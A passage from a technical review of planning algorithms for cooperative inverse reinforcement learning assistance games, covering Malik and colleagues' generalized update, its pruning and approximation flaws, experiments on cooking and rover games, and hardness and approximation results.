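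These gains are larger than the factors of 9 and 27 that Theorem 2 gives for a single step with two and three recipes, as expected if the gains compound across steps. They are smaller than the ratios between the unpruned two-step plans, which makes sense because both versions prune. Tripling the number of recipes from two to six made the modified version only 4.3 times slower. Five data points are too few to show how it would scale to hundreds of recipes, but they show no sign of the explosive growth that stopped the standard version at four recipes.

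Adding ingredients slowed both methods more. When Malik and colleagues kept the number of recipes constant and went from two ingredients to three, the standard version failed to finish within two hours. The modified version finished in five seconds, which was still far longer than it took on any two-ingredient game. The third ingredient gives the robot both another action and another observation, which raises the number of three-step plans from 1.6 million to about four trillion.

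The experiment's comparison is convincing because both versions solve the same games exactly and the failures of the standard version fit the plan counts. However, the baseline is the 2016 reduction with an off-the-shelf exact solver, so most of the speedup reflects how inefficient that reduction was. The experiment provides little evidence of how large a game any exact method can handle, and its cooking games are tiny. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the update into two approximate planners, PBVI and POMCP.

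### Humans who make mistakes

The paper's title calls the update "generalized" because the human in it need not be rational. In line 5 of the algorithm, π_H can be any rule that turns her Q-values into probabilities of acting:

$$\alpha_\sigma(x) = r(x) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(x, \cdot, \sigma)\big)\, Q_H(x, a^H, \sigma)$$

The best-known such rule describes a *Boltzmann-rational* human, who takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_H). The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, she picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 99.3% when β = 5. An ε-greedy human takes the best action except in a fraction ε of cases, when she picks at random. Malik and colleagues ran tests with ten simulated humans: a rational one, Boltzmann humans with β of 1 and 5, and ε-greedy humans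 with ε of 0.1 and 0.01, each with and without a systematic preference for waiting.

This improves on the coordinator, whose solution assumes a human who never errs. Fisac and colleagues' *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had already dropped that assumption, but only for Boltzmann humans and with a solver that divides the space of beliefs into a grid. The modified update allows many more kinds of human without adding computing time, since computing a weighted average takes about as long as finding a maximum.

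The requirement that her behaviour depend on her Q-values is still demanding. Those values are calculated from the robot's actual plan, so she may choose carelessly but can't be mistaken about what the robot will do. They also account for her own later carelessness, because the alpha-vectors of the shorter plans include it. The requirement excludes people who act on something other than value, such as the cook who copies the robot's previous action.

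### When pruning discards a useful plan

Theorem 1 covers only a rational human. Its proof relies on the inner maximum, which the generalized update replaces with an average. With this change, the pruning step determines whether the algorithm still finds the best plan. A small calculation, which is not in the 2018 paper, shows that the algorithm can miss it.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) states the standard result that pruning is safe in an ordinary POMDP. If one alpha-vector is at least as high as another in every state, the solver can delete the lower one at any iteration, because it will never contribute to a later solution. Replacing a continuation with a better one never makes a longer plan worse. Pruning is also safe when the human is rational, because raising one of her Q-values can't lower the maximum.

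Raising the value of one option can lower a Boltzmann human's expected value. With β = 5 and two options worth 1 and 0, she picks the first with probability 0.993, so her expected value is 0.993. If the second option's value rises from 0 to 0.4, she picks it 4.7% of the time instead of 0.7%, giving up the better option each time, and her expected value falls to 0.972. Any value for the second option between 0 and about 0.986 leaves her worse off than 0 does.

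A dominated plan can therefore be part of the best plan. Suppose the human makes either a good move or a clumsy one, and the robot then either helps or does nothing. Helping is worth 1 after the good move and 0.4 after the clumsy one, while doing nothing is always worth 0. At the last step, helping is at least as good in every state, so the algorithm prunes "do nothing". One step earlier, the only plan left is to help after either move, which is worth 0.972. Helping after the good move and doing nothing after the clumsy one is worth 0.993, but the algorithm can no longer build that plan.

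Research on single agents had already found the underlying defect. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) examined whether the Boltzmann average, used in place of the maximum in value iteration, is a *non-expansion*. An operator is a non-expansion if, when no input changes by more than some amount, the output doesn't either. The maximum and the ε-greedy mixture of maximum and mean are non-expansions, but the Boltzmann average is not. In their example with two states and two actions, value iteration has two different fixed points for a range of β, so its answer depends on where it starts. This defect is closely related to the pruning failure. Adding a constant to all the options adds the same constant to the Boltzmann average. Any average with this property that never fell when an option improved would be a non-expansion, so the Boltzmann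 average must sometimes fall when an option improves.

How much this matters depends on the human model. Differentiating the Boltzmann average shows that raising an option's value lowers the average exactly when the option is more than 1/β below it. In the cooking game, values lie between 0 and 1, so this can't happen with β = 1, and deleting plans that are worse in every state does no harm. With β = 5, it happens for any option more than 0.2 below the average. As β grows further, the human makes fewer mistakes and the possible loss shrinks again. An ε-greedy human causes no problem at any ε, because improving an option never lowers the maximum or the mean.

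Asadi and Littman also offer an alternative to the Boltzmann average, which they call mellowmax:

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(q) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega q_i}\Big)$$

Asadi and Littman's mellowmax operator never decreases when one of its inputs increases. They also derive a rule for choosing actions whose expected value equals the operator's output. It is a Boltzmann rule with β adjusted in each state. A human who followed this rule would meet Malik and colleagues' condition, so pruning would be safe. But Asadi and Littman designed the rule to make learning algorithms converge, not to describe how people choose.

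### A robot that commits to being unhelpful

The better plan in the example requires the robot to earn 0 if the human makes the clumsy move, even though it could still earn 0.4 by helping. Refusing to help is useful only because the prospect of it makes the clumsy move less attractive to the human. The plan therefore achieves its value of 0.993 only if the robot can commit to not helping and the human knows it will follow through. A robot that reconsiders after each move would help, and a human who foresaw this would act as in the plan worth 0.972.

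Game theorists know this effect from games in which a leader announces a strategy and an imperfect follower responds to it. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) compares two solutions against a follower who chooses by a rule such as Boltzmann's. In the first, the leader commits to the best strategy given how the follower will respond, while in the second, the leader's strategy only has to be a best response to what the follower ends up doing. The solutions coincide when both players in a zero-sum game are fully rational, but they differ when the follower is imperfect, and the best commitment may then use actions that do strictly worse than some other action whatever the follower does. The paper's examples are zero-sum, so the leader gains from the follower's errors, whereas the robot wants to prevent them.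 Both the leader and the robot benefit by changing how often the other player makes each choice.

One might prefer the pruned answer, since few people would want a household robot that abandons them after a mistake in order to discourage mistakes. But the algorithm does not reliably avoid such threats, because a goal that the human almost certainly doesn't have can bring them back. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the human has a second goal, for which doing nothing is worth 1 after either move and helping is worth 0. "Do nothing" is now the best choice in some states, so it survives pruning. The algorithm can then use it as the reply to the clumsy move, and it returns the plan with the threat, worth 0.993. After a clumsy move, the first goal would still have a probability of about 87%, so the robot would do better to help.

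For a Boltzmann human, the published algorithm isn't guaranteed to find either the best plan for a robot that can commit or the plan of a robot that can't. Without the pruning step, it would find the best conditional plan under commitment, because the generalized update still computes each plan's value correctly. Skipping pruning is computationally feasible in a two-step kitchen with three ingredients, but not in a three-step one.

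## Approximate planners built on the update

Malik and colleagues built the update into two standard approximate planners for games too large to solve exactly. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) plans only for a chosen set of beliefs. Partially observable Monte-Carlo planning (POMCP) estimates values by simulating the game thousands of times.

The exact update needs the robot's whole plan to compute the human's response. PBVI and POMCP are fast because they choose the parts of a plan separately. This is hard to combine with the exact update, since the human's response to one part depends on the others.

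### Planning at chosen beliefs

A *belief point* is a belief for which the planner keeps the best plan it has found. In the kitchen, one point might be "bread and meat on the counter, 70% chance of soup". PBVI stores at most one alpha-vector per point. It values any other belief using the stored vector with the highest average value under that belief.

In an ordinary POMDP, the backup at a belief point b is

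$$V(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_x b(x)\,r(x) + \gamma \sum_{z} \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_{x} b(x) \sum_{x'} P(x', z \mid x, a)\,\alpha(x')\Big]$$

where Γ is the set of vectors stored for the next time step. The inner maximum picks the best continuation for one observation at a time. With ten stored vectors and four observations, an exact backup builds 10,000 plans per action, while the point-based backup makes 40 comparisons per action at each point. Pineau and colleagues show that a full round of these backups takes polynomial time.

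The planner then adds new belief points and repeats the backups. In the 2018 version, it simulates one step from each existing belief for every robot action and keeps the new belief farthest from those it already has.

Malik and colleagues bring in the human by replacing the fixed probabilities P with her computed response:

$$P(x', a^H \mid x, a^R, \alpha) = T(x, a^H, a^R, x')\cdot \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(x, \cdot, a^R, \alpha)\big)$$

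This creates a problem they do not discuss. The robot's best reply to bread depends on which goals would lead the human to make bread, and that depends on the robot's replies to her other actions. Suppose the robot opens with meat. If it will answer tomatoes with bread, a human who wants soup opens with tomatoes. Bread then signals that she wants a sandwich, and the robot can safely wait. If it will answer tomatoes by waiting, opening with tomatoes is useless to her, so she may open with bread whichever dish she wants.

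The published backup formula nevertheless picks the robot's reply to each human action separately. It computes the probability of each action as if the robot would follow that reply's plan α whatever the human did, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. A hand calculation, not in the 2018 paper, shows this for the two-step kitchen. Suppose the robot is certain that the human wants a sandwich, the robot starts with meat, and the human chooses evenly between equally good actions.

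- If the robot will wait at the second step, she has to open with bread, so bread has probability 1.
- If the robot will make bread at the second step, she can open with bread or with nothing, so nothing has probability ½.

The formula selects "wait" as the reply to bread and "make bread" as the reply to nothing, then adds their values. With γ = 1, this gives the opening a value of 1½, although the total reward in the game is at most 1.

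The paper's pseudocode refers to a plan with a separate reply to each human action, as in the exact update, but doesn't specify how the planner finds those replies. Trying every combination of replies would be correct, but it would require the heavy computation that PBVI was designed to avoid. The reported scores never exceed the maximum possible in the game, so the experimental code presumably did not follow the printed formula literally.

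### What the error bound guarantees

Theorem 3 of the 2018 paper states that the error of the adapted PBVI is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\varepsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief point. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Pineau and colleagues had proved the same bound for ordinary POMDPs. In their proof, a single backup has an error of at most ε_B times the largest possible difference between two plans' total rewards, (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). Adding up the errors of successive backups contributes the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

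The bound is very loose for the cooking game. The highest score in the PBVI experiment was 0.9025, which is 0.95² and suggests that γ was 0.95. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then 400 × ε_B. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, a planner covering all beliefs would need about 4,000 evenly spaced points for every possible counter with two recipes, and at least 25 billion with four. Much of this looseness arises because the bound allows for a reward at every step of an endless game. A two-step kitchen game gives a single reward of at most 1 and needs only two backups. Repeating the proof with those facts gives a bound of 1.95 × ε_B.

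A planner also needs to cover only the beliefs that can arise. If four recipes start out equally likely and a rational human follows a definite rule, her actions only eliminate recipes, which leaves 15 possible beliefs per counter. Including them all would make ε_B zero. Beliefs spread out much more when the human makes mistakes, because no action then rules a recipe out completely. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) points out that the bound depends on how closely the points are spaced, but the algorithms in use do not sample beliefs uniformly. Their practical success therefore comes more from which points they choose than from this guarantee.

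The proof of Theorem 3 also has a gap. It is meant to show that each backup is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates of the value function closer together by a factor of γ. But the proof holds the human's behaviour fixed while comparing the two estimates, even though her behaviour is computed from them. The backup is still a contraction if the human is rational and the planner finds the best combination of replies, because the result then equals the coordinator's backup in an ordinary POMDP. The argument fails for a Boltzmann-rational human because improving one of her options can lower the average value of her choice, a problem Asadi and Littman identified.

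### Searching by simulation

POMCP plans during the game, one move at a time. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, describe a search tree whose nodes are histories, each a sequence of actions and observations. Every simulation begins by drawing a hidden state at random from the current belief. In the kitchen, this means guessing a recipe and playing the game out as if the guess were true. While the simulation is inside the tree, the planner chooses the action with the highest value of

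$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

V(ha) is the average reward so far after taking action a at history h, and the N's are visit counts. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions the planner has rarely tried. Once the simulation leaves the tree, the planner picks random actions until the simulation ends, then uses the total reward to update every average along the path.

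The planner never has to list all the states or calculate a belief by Bayes' rule. Each node stores the hidden state of each simulation that reached it, and the planner uses this sample as its belief if the real game reaches that node's history. Silver and Veness used the method on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states.

Large action sets are a much bigger problem for POMCP than large state spaces. Amato and Oliehoek (2014) explain in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* that POMCP keeps separate statistics for every joint action at every node and has to try each one at least a few times. In a kitchen with six ingredients and two recipes, the coordinator has 343 actions. Over two steps, there are more than 200,000 combinations of a first action, the human's visible move and a second action. A search with 30,000 samples can't try most of them even once.

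In the adapted POMCP, the planner chooses only the robot's action, which leaves seven options in the same kitchen. The human's action comes from running estimates of her Q-values. Each node stores a separate array of them for every θ. After a simulation with parameter θ and total reward R from that point on, the planner updates the entry for the action she took:

$$V_\theta(h a^R a^H) \leftarrow V_\theta(h a^R a^H) + \frac{R - V_\theta(h a^R a^H)}{N_\theta(h a^R a^H)}$$

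When a simulation draws "soup", the simulated human chooses the action with the highest soup estimate plus exploration bonus. The robot's averages are not split by recipe, so its choices can depend only on what it has seen. Over two steps, there are now 343 combinations of a robot action, a human action and a second robot action to explore.

### What convergence in the limit leaves open

According to Theorem 4, with "suitable exploration", the adapted POMCP's value estimates converge in probability to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. After N visits to a history, its average error should be of order log(N)/N. According to the proof, the search tries every human action infinitely often, so the human's estimated Q-values become correct. Her behaviour is then fixed, and Silver and Veness's convergence theorem for POMCP applies.

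A guarantee of this kind doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree on which UCT, the tree search that POMCP is based on, performs badly. At each step, leaving the best path gives a fairly good reward immediately, but the full reward comes only at the end of the path. The search therefore spends almost all its time on the early exits. They show that when the tree is 20 steps deep, a version of UCT with a larger exploration bonus needs at least 10^156,837 simulations to find the full reward. UCT with the usual logarithmic bonus takes even longer. The tree is an artificial worst case, and a two-step kitchen problem is much shallower.

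The stated convergence rate is also in doubt. Silver and Veness took their convergence result from the original analysis of UCT, which *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) found incomplete. The original analysis assumes that the averages inside the tree settle exponentially fast, which is unlikely because the choices further down keep changing. The 2019 paper repaired the result for fully observable problems by replacing the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the visit count. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) extended the repair to a corrected version of POMCP and gave the first probabilistic error bounds for a finite number of simulations. This extension could cover the coordinator's POMDP, but it doesn't directly cover the adapted search because it assumes fixed observation probabilities. In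 the adapted search, the observations are the human's actions, whose probabilities change as her estimates improve.

More simulations may not always help, either, because the estimates for the human and the robot can be consistent with each other but far from optimal. Suppose a human wants tea or coffee with equal probability, and can put out a red or a blue cup before the robot serves a drink. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and water is always worth 0.7. In the best pair of strategies, the human puts out a different cup for each drink and the robot serves the drink that cup signals, which earns 1. But if the tea drinker and the coffee drinker both use the two cups equally often early in the search, tea and coffee are each worth 0.5 on average after either cup, so the robot learns to serve water. Neither drinker then has a reason to prefer one cup, and the exploration bonus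 keeps both cups in roughly equal use. The search can stay at 0.7 however long it runs, so Theorem 4 does not hold for every CIRL game.

This is the same trap as the coin toss in the lava game. The exact update avoids it by evaluating "tea after red, coffee after blue" as a single plan. POMCP on the coordinator's problem also avoids it, because "red for tea, blue for coffee" is a single action with its own average. The adapted search drops such rules to save time, so it can fall into the trap.

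### The experiments

Malik and colleagues tested three versions of POMCP on cooking games, giving each 30,000 samples: standard POMCP on the coordinator's problem, their own adaptation, and FV-POMCP. Amato and Oliehoek had designed FV-POMCP for teams with many joint actions. It keeps statistics for small groups of agents and adds them up, which works well when the value of a joint action is roughly a sum of separate contributions. When it isn't, as with a recipe that gives a reward only for an exact combination of ingredients, the estimates can converge to the wrong values.

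With two recipes, the adapted version scored highest at every number of ingredients. Standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients. FV-POMCP did better, but its scores varied widely. With six and seven ingredients, only the adapted version solved the game within 30,000 samples. It also converged faster than the others in a 500,000-sample run on the six-ingredient game.

The advantage is less clear with more recipes. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version averaged 0.631 ± 0.221, against 0.511 ± 0.124 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 ± 0.183 for standard POMCP. If the ± values are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, a single run of FV-POMCP would beat a single run of the adapted version about one time in three. The results for six and seven ingredients are stronger evidence of an advantage, because the other planners failed outright on those problems.

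An appendix reports the PBVI results after one hour of computing. The standard and adapted versions both scored 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version scored 0. The adapted version scored 0.9025 with five, six and seven. In a separate test with four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.67875 and the standard one 0.45125. If a correct dish earns 0.9025, the adapted version got the dish right about three quarters of the time and the standard version about half the time.

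The second test domain, also in the appendix, adapts RockSample, a standard POMDP benchmark about a Mars rover. A human who knows the scientific value of each rock drives the rover for part of the day, and it drives itself for the rest. The grid had 25 squares and four rocks. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, POMCP and FV-POMCP used up 16 GB of memory almost immediately. The adapted POMCP handled two steps each for the human and the rover within two hours. Malik and colleagues report that it found the optimal policy, though POMCP does not prove that a policy is optimal.

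They also stress that one of the games they solved had about 10^10 states. The number of states is a weak measure of difficulty for a sampling planner, as the Pac-Man result shows. The rover game has only 400 combinations of rover position and sampled rocks, yet both rival planners failed on it because it had too many joint actions. The number of possible goals matters more for CIRL, and it stayed small. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, count the 2018 paper among studies with around ten or fewer reward parameters, whereas their own tree search, guided by a learned network, handles more than 10^400 possible goals.

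The 2018 scores, now mainly of historical interest, show that removing decision rules helps approximate planners as well as exact ones, at least in small games where the alternative is to search the coordinator's full action set. They don't show that the adapted planners are reliable. Malik and colleagues limited their pilot study with people to two-step games, because only POMCP could solve longer ones and its solutions might vary in quality from run to run. Despite the exponential saving, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to choose its actions during the interaction. Fernández Fisac also co-authored the 2018 paper.

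## What no solver can avoid: proved limits

The 2018 planners no longer search through decision rules, but they still have to choose a robot reply to every human action. A better algorithm might make that fast too, unless the problem itself is hard. Hardness theorems can show that it is, but each one applies only to the problem it is stated for, and most of the relevant ones are about problems related to CIRL games rather than the games themselves.

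### Which problem each theorem covers

The main results, roughly from the hardest problem to the easiest, all concern whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward.

- Infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs. Bernstein and colleagues take this result from Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) and extend it to infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case.
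- Finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, by Bernstein and colleagues' theorem.
- Finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. If the agent receives no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete.
- Assisting a human whose behaviour is fixed, over a finite horizon, is PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved this in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*.
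- A single joint decision by two agents who each have private information is NP-hard. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it is already hard when one agent has two actions and the other has three.
- A single round of an assistance game, in which the human acts and the assistant replies, is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

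Despite undecidability, a solver can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy when the discount factor is below 1, by ignoring rewards so distant that discounting makes them negligible. It can't always decide whether the exact optimum reaches a threshold. The undecidability theorem is about POMDPs in general, where the hidden state can change, so it doesn't directly cover games in which θ stays fixed.

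Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even unlimited computation beforehand would probably not let an agent act optimally with only polynomial time and memory during the game. Settling for a decent policy doesn't help in general either. For several kinds of POMDP, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that an efficient algorithm guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the optimum either can't exist or could exist only if something unlikely were true, such as P = NP.

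Bernstein and colleagues' proof shows where the extra difficulty of Dec-POMDPs comes from. It starts from the NEXP-complete puzzle of covering an enormous grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the corresponding planning problem, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. Both lose a point if the two tiles break the rules, for instance because the agents saw the same square and named different tiles. Neither knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. The planning problem is tiny compared with the grid, because 40 coin tosses are enough to pick two squares from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024.

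This construction fails in a CIRL game because the human sees everything the robot sees. She would know the robot's square and could choose a tile to match it without needing a tiling of the whole grid. The NEXP theorem therefore gives no lower bound for CIRL games.

### Helping a human whose behaviour is fixed

Fern and Tadepalli study the robot's best-response problem, which they call a *hidden-goal MDP*. The human and the robot take turns. The human's action depends only on the current state and her goal, and her rule for choosing it can be random and need not be good. The robot knows the rule and sees everything except the goal. In the worst case, this problem is no easier than POMDPs in general, even though its only hidden part never changes.

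Surprisingly, a hidden-goal MDP stays PSPACE-complete even in a deterministic world, because the human can supply the randomness. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that ordinary POMDPs drop to NP-complete when nothing in them happens at random.

The proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. One example is the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)", where each variable is true or false. The human tosses a coin to set x₁, then the assistant sets x₂. The human's hidden goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, and the reward is 1 if that clause ends up true. An assistant that always sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁ makes both clauses true, so it earns 1 whatever the goal. If the formula were false, every policy would fail for some clause after some sequence of tosses, and the expected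 reward would be below 1. An algorithm that could tell whether an expected reward of 1 is possible could therefore decide whether any formula of this kind is true, with any number of alternating variables. Deciding this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Fern and colleagues call these instances "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Someone who walks towards a door or clicks through folders usually reveals the goal quickly. Assuming P and PSPACE differ, the theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every fixed human, but it gives little indication of how hard the problem is with the people an assistant is likely to meet.

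The proof doesn't cover CIRL games directly, since the human there adapts to the robot. A variant that is not in either paper does cover them. In this variant, chance sets x₁ and the robot sets x₂. The human has a button that she can press once, which gives a reward of 1 if the variable just set makes her clause true and 0 otherwise. She and the robot can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true, so finding an optimal policy pair is PSPACE-hard.

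Solving a CIRL game is also no harder than PSPACE when the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the game. A computer can evaluate the coordinator's value formula one branch at a time, storing only a decision rule, a robot action and a belief for each round. This takes a very long time but only polynomial memory. CIRL games with such horizons are therefore PSPACE-complete, like POMDPs, and probably much easier than Dec-POMDPs in the worst case. The 2018 update removed an exponential factor from the running time, but no update can solve every such game in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

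### Helper actions

To find problems that are easier to solve, Fern and Tadepalli restricted what the assistant can do. In a *helper-action MDP*, every human action has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before the human walks through it. The assistant offers one helper action at a time. If the human considers the matching action good for reaching her goal, she takes it and both earn a reward of 1. If not, she acts as she would have alone, with no penalty.

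Many software assistants fit this description, for example one that suggests folders when a user saves a file. The kitchen robot doesn't, because adding the wrong ingredient spoils the meal.

The restriction alone doesn't lower the worst case. Further assumptions do:

- If the environment is random, maximising the expected reward is still PSPACE-complete.
- If the environment is deterministic and the number of acceptable actions in any state, for any one goal, stays below a constant, minimising the worst-case number of rejected offers is NP-complete.
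- If the environment is deterministic and each goal allows only one acceptable action in each state, minimising the worst-case number of rejected offers takes polynomial time.

When each goal has only one acceptable action in each state, a simple rule also maximises the expected reward, even in a random environment. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the human has done, and offers the action that is acceptable for the goals with the greatest total initial probability. This rule is *myopic* because it never makes an offer to learn something for later.

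The rule does well in every helper-action MDP, including the PSPACE-complete ones. Each rejection at least halves the total initial probability of the goals still on the list. If the offer suited half of that probability or more, the rejection eliminates all those goals. If it suited less than half, then the action the human took instead suits less than half too, since the assistant had offered the most widely acceptable action. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

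$$H = -\sum_{g} p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

where p(g) is the initial probability of goal g. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten wrong suggestions, however long the task. Fern and Tadepalli also construct cases in which every assistant makes at least half that many on average, so little room remains for a cleverer method. An assistant with mistaken initial probabilities pays a further penalty, equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

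In the polynomial case, the smallest number of rejected offers that an assistant can guarantee is exactly the *tree rank*, which is the rank of the root in a tree of all the paths the human might take. The tree branches wherever different goals lead her different ways. A leaf has rank 0. If two or more children of a node tie for the highest rank, the node's rank is one higher than theirs. Otherwise, it equals the highest rank among its children.

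Suppose a person walks down a corridor with a thousand rooms along it. The tree of her choices has rank 1. If the assistant always predicts that she will walk on, it is wrong at most once, because turning off shows which room she wants. A building in which every passage forks in two, with 1,024 rooms at the ends, has a tree of rank 10, so the shape of the choices can matter much more than the number of goals. A computer can find the rank in time proportional to the size of the tree.

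Fern and colleagues also found that looking further ahead than the myopic rule improved their assistants only slightly but took much more computation. Although hidden-goal problems can be as hard as any POMDP, much ordinary assistance is apparently easier.

### One round with a human who adapts

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues return to the joint problem, in which the human's behaviour is part of the solution, and restrict it to a single exchange. The human sees her preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and replies. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the two actions and θ. In the terms of earlier sections, this is a two-step CIRL game in which only the human's move matters at the first step and only the robot's at the second.

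The problem is hard because a planner must choose the robot's reply to each human action. If the robot had to move at the same time as the human, the problem would be easy, because the planner could try each robot action in turn and let the human choose her best action for each θ.

With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, the number of policy pairs is

$$M_H^{\,N}\cdot M_A^{\,M_H}$$

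The first factor is the number of ways to assign a human action to each preference, and the second is the number of ways to assign a reply to each human action.

Suppose a guest wants tea, coffee or juice with equal probability, and can put out a red or a blue cup before the assistant serves one of the three drinks. The right drink is worth 1. The guest has 2³ = 8 policies and the assistant has 3² = 9, so there are 72 pairs of policies. For any assistant policy, the guest's best response is to put out whichever cup gets her the right drink, if either does, so the planner only has to compare the nine assistant policies. Three of them serve the same drink after both cups and earn ⅓ on average. The other six serve two different drinks and earn ⅔, which is the best possible because two cups can't distinguish three drinks.

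When the human best-responds, the factor M_H^N disappears, as it did in the 2018 update, but M_A^(M_H) remains. With ten cups and twenty drinks, the remaining factor is about ten trillion.

### Why the remaining search is hard

The *maximum coverage* problem is to pick k sets from a collection so that they cover as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it can be written as an assistance game.

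Suppose a worker needs one of 200 tools, each equally likely. The assistant can fetch any of 50 trays, each holding a fixed selection of tools, and the worker can make ten different hand signals. The reward is 1 if the tray contains the right tool. Ten signals can call for at most ten trays, so choosing the assistant's policy amounts to choosing ten trays. A sensible worker signals for a tray that holds her tool if one of the ten does, so the best policy uses the ten trays that together hold the most different tools. There are about ten billion ways to pick ten trays out of 50. Any coverage problem translates the same way, with elements as tools, sets as trays and k as the number of signals.

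Randomised policies do not avoid this limit. Once the worker's signalling is fixed, the assistant can work out which tools each signal might mean and fetch the tray with the highest chance of success, so it can always replace a random policy with a deterministic one that does at least as well. The same calculation shows that in a single round, either player's best response to the other's fixed policy is easy to compute, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the two policies together.

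This NP-hardness result still holds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But it is now weaker evidence that solving these games takes exponential time, because 3-SAT can be solved in only about exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026).

### Why 63% is achievable and more is not

Coverage problems have the helpful property of diminishing returns. A tray adds fewer new tools when the assistant has already chosen many other trays. Functions with this property are called *submodular*.

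Suppose the best ten trays together hold all 200 tools, and the assistant picks ten trays greedily, each time taking the one that adds the most new tools. At every step, the best ten trays contain all the tools still missing, so at least one of them contains a tenth or more of those tools. The greedy pick adds at least as many, so each pick reduces the number of missing tools by at least a tenth. After ten picks, at most 0.9¹⁰ of the tools, or about 35%, are missing. In general, after k picks the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is always below 1/e. Greedy selection therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%.

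In a general assistance game, the human's action affects the reward as well as carrying information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe an assistant policy as a set S of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the reply to it. For a human with preference θ, the policy is worth

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H,\, a^R)\in S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

because she chooses the pair she likes best. Extra pairs again have diminishing returns. But S can contain only one reply to each human action, and under this constraint the greedy argument no longer guarantees 63%.

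The algorithm instead starts with a relaxed problem in which the assistant can split each reply among several actions, such as 70% tea and 30% coffee after a red cup. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the relaxed score for a given θ is the total weight on pairs that would satisfy her, capped at 1. Standard methods can efficiently maximise the average of these scores, and the maximum is at least as high as the true optimum.

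The algorithm then turns the weights into a definite policy. The simplest way is to draw one reply for each human action, using the weights as probabilities. If the satisfying pairs have a total weight of 1, spread over k human actions, the chance of drawing at least one of them is at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. This bound is ¾ for two human actions and never falls below 1 − 1/e. The published algorithm draws the replies by swap rounding, a more elaborate method with the same guarantee. Rewards between 0 and 1 need one more step, which splits them into levels and treats each as a yes-or-no reward.

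No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rely on Feige's (1998) theorem that it is NP-hard to tell coverage problems in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + δ, however small the positive number δ is. An algorithm that guaranteed 64% of the optimum could tell them apart, because when δ is small enough, it would reach 64% coverage on every problem of the first kind and on none of the second.

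The corresponding theorem for algorithms that learn by playing, which may act at random, assumes that RP and NP differ. RP is the class of problems for which an efficient randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the answer is "yes", says so with at least some constant probability. A learner that beat 1 − 1/e could practise on randomly drawn tools until one of its policies showed which kind of coverage problem it faced. Every problem in NP would then be in RP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

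A guarantee of 63% is better than anything available for POMDPs in general, but it can still be weak. In the game with three drinks it comes to 0.42, not much more than the ⅓ that an assistant gets by always serving tea. The guarantee has to hold even for the worst game, though, so an algorithm may do much better on most others.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

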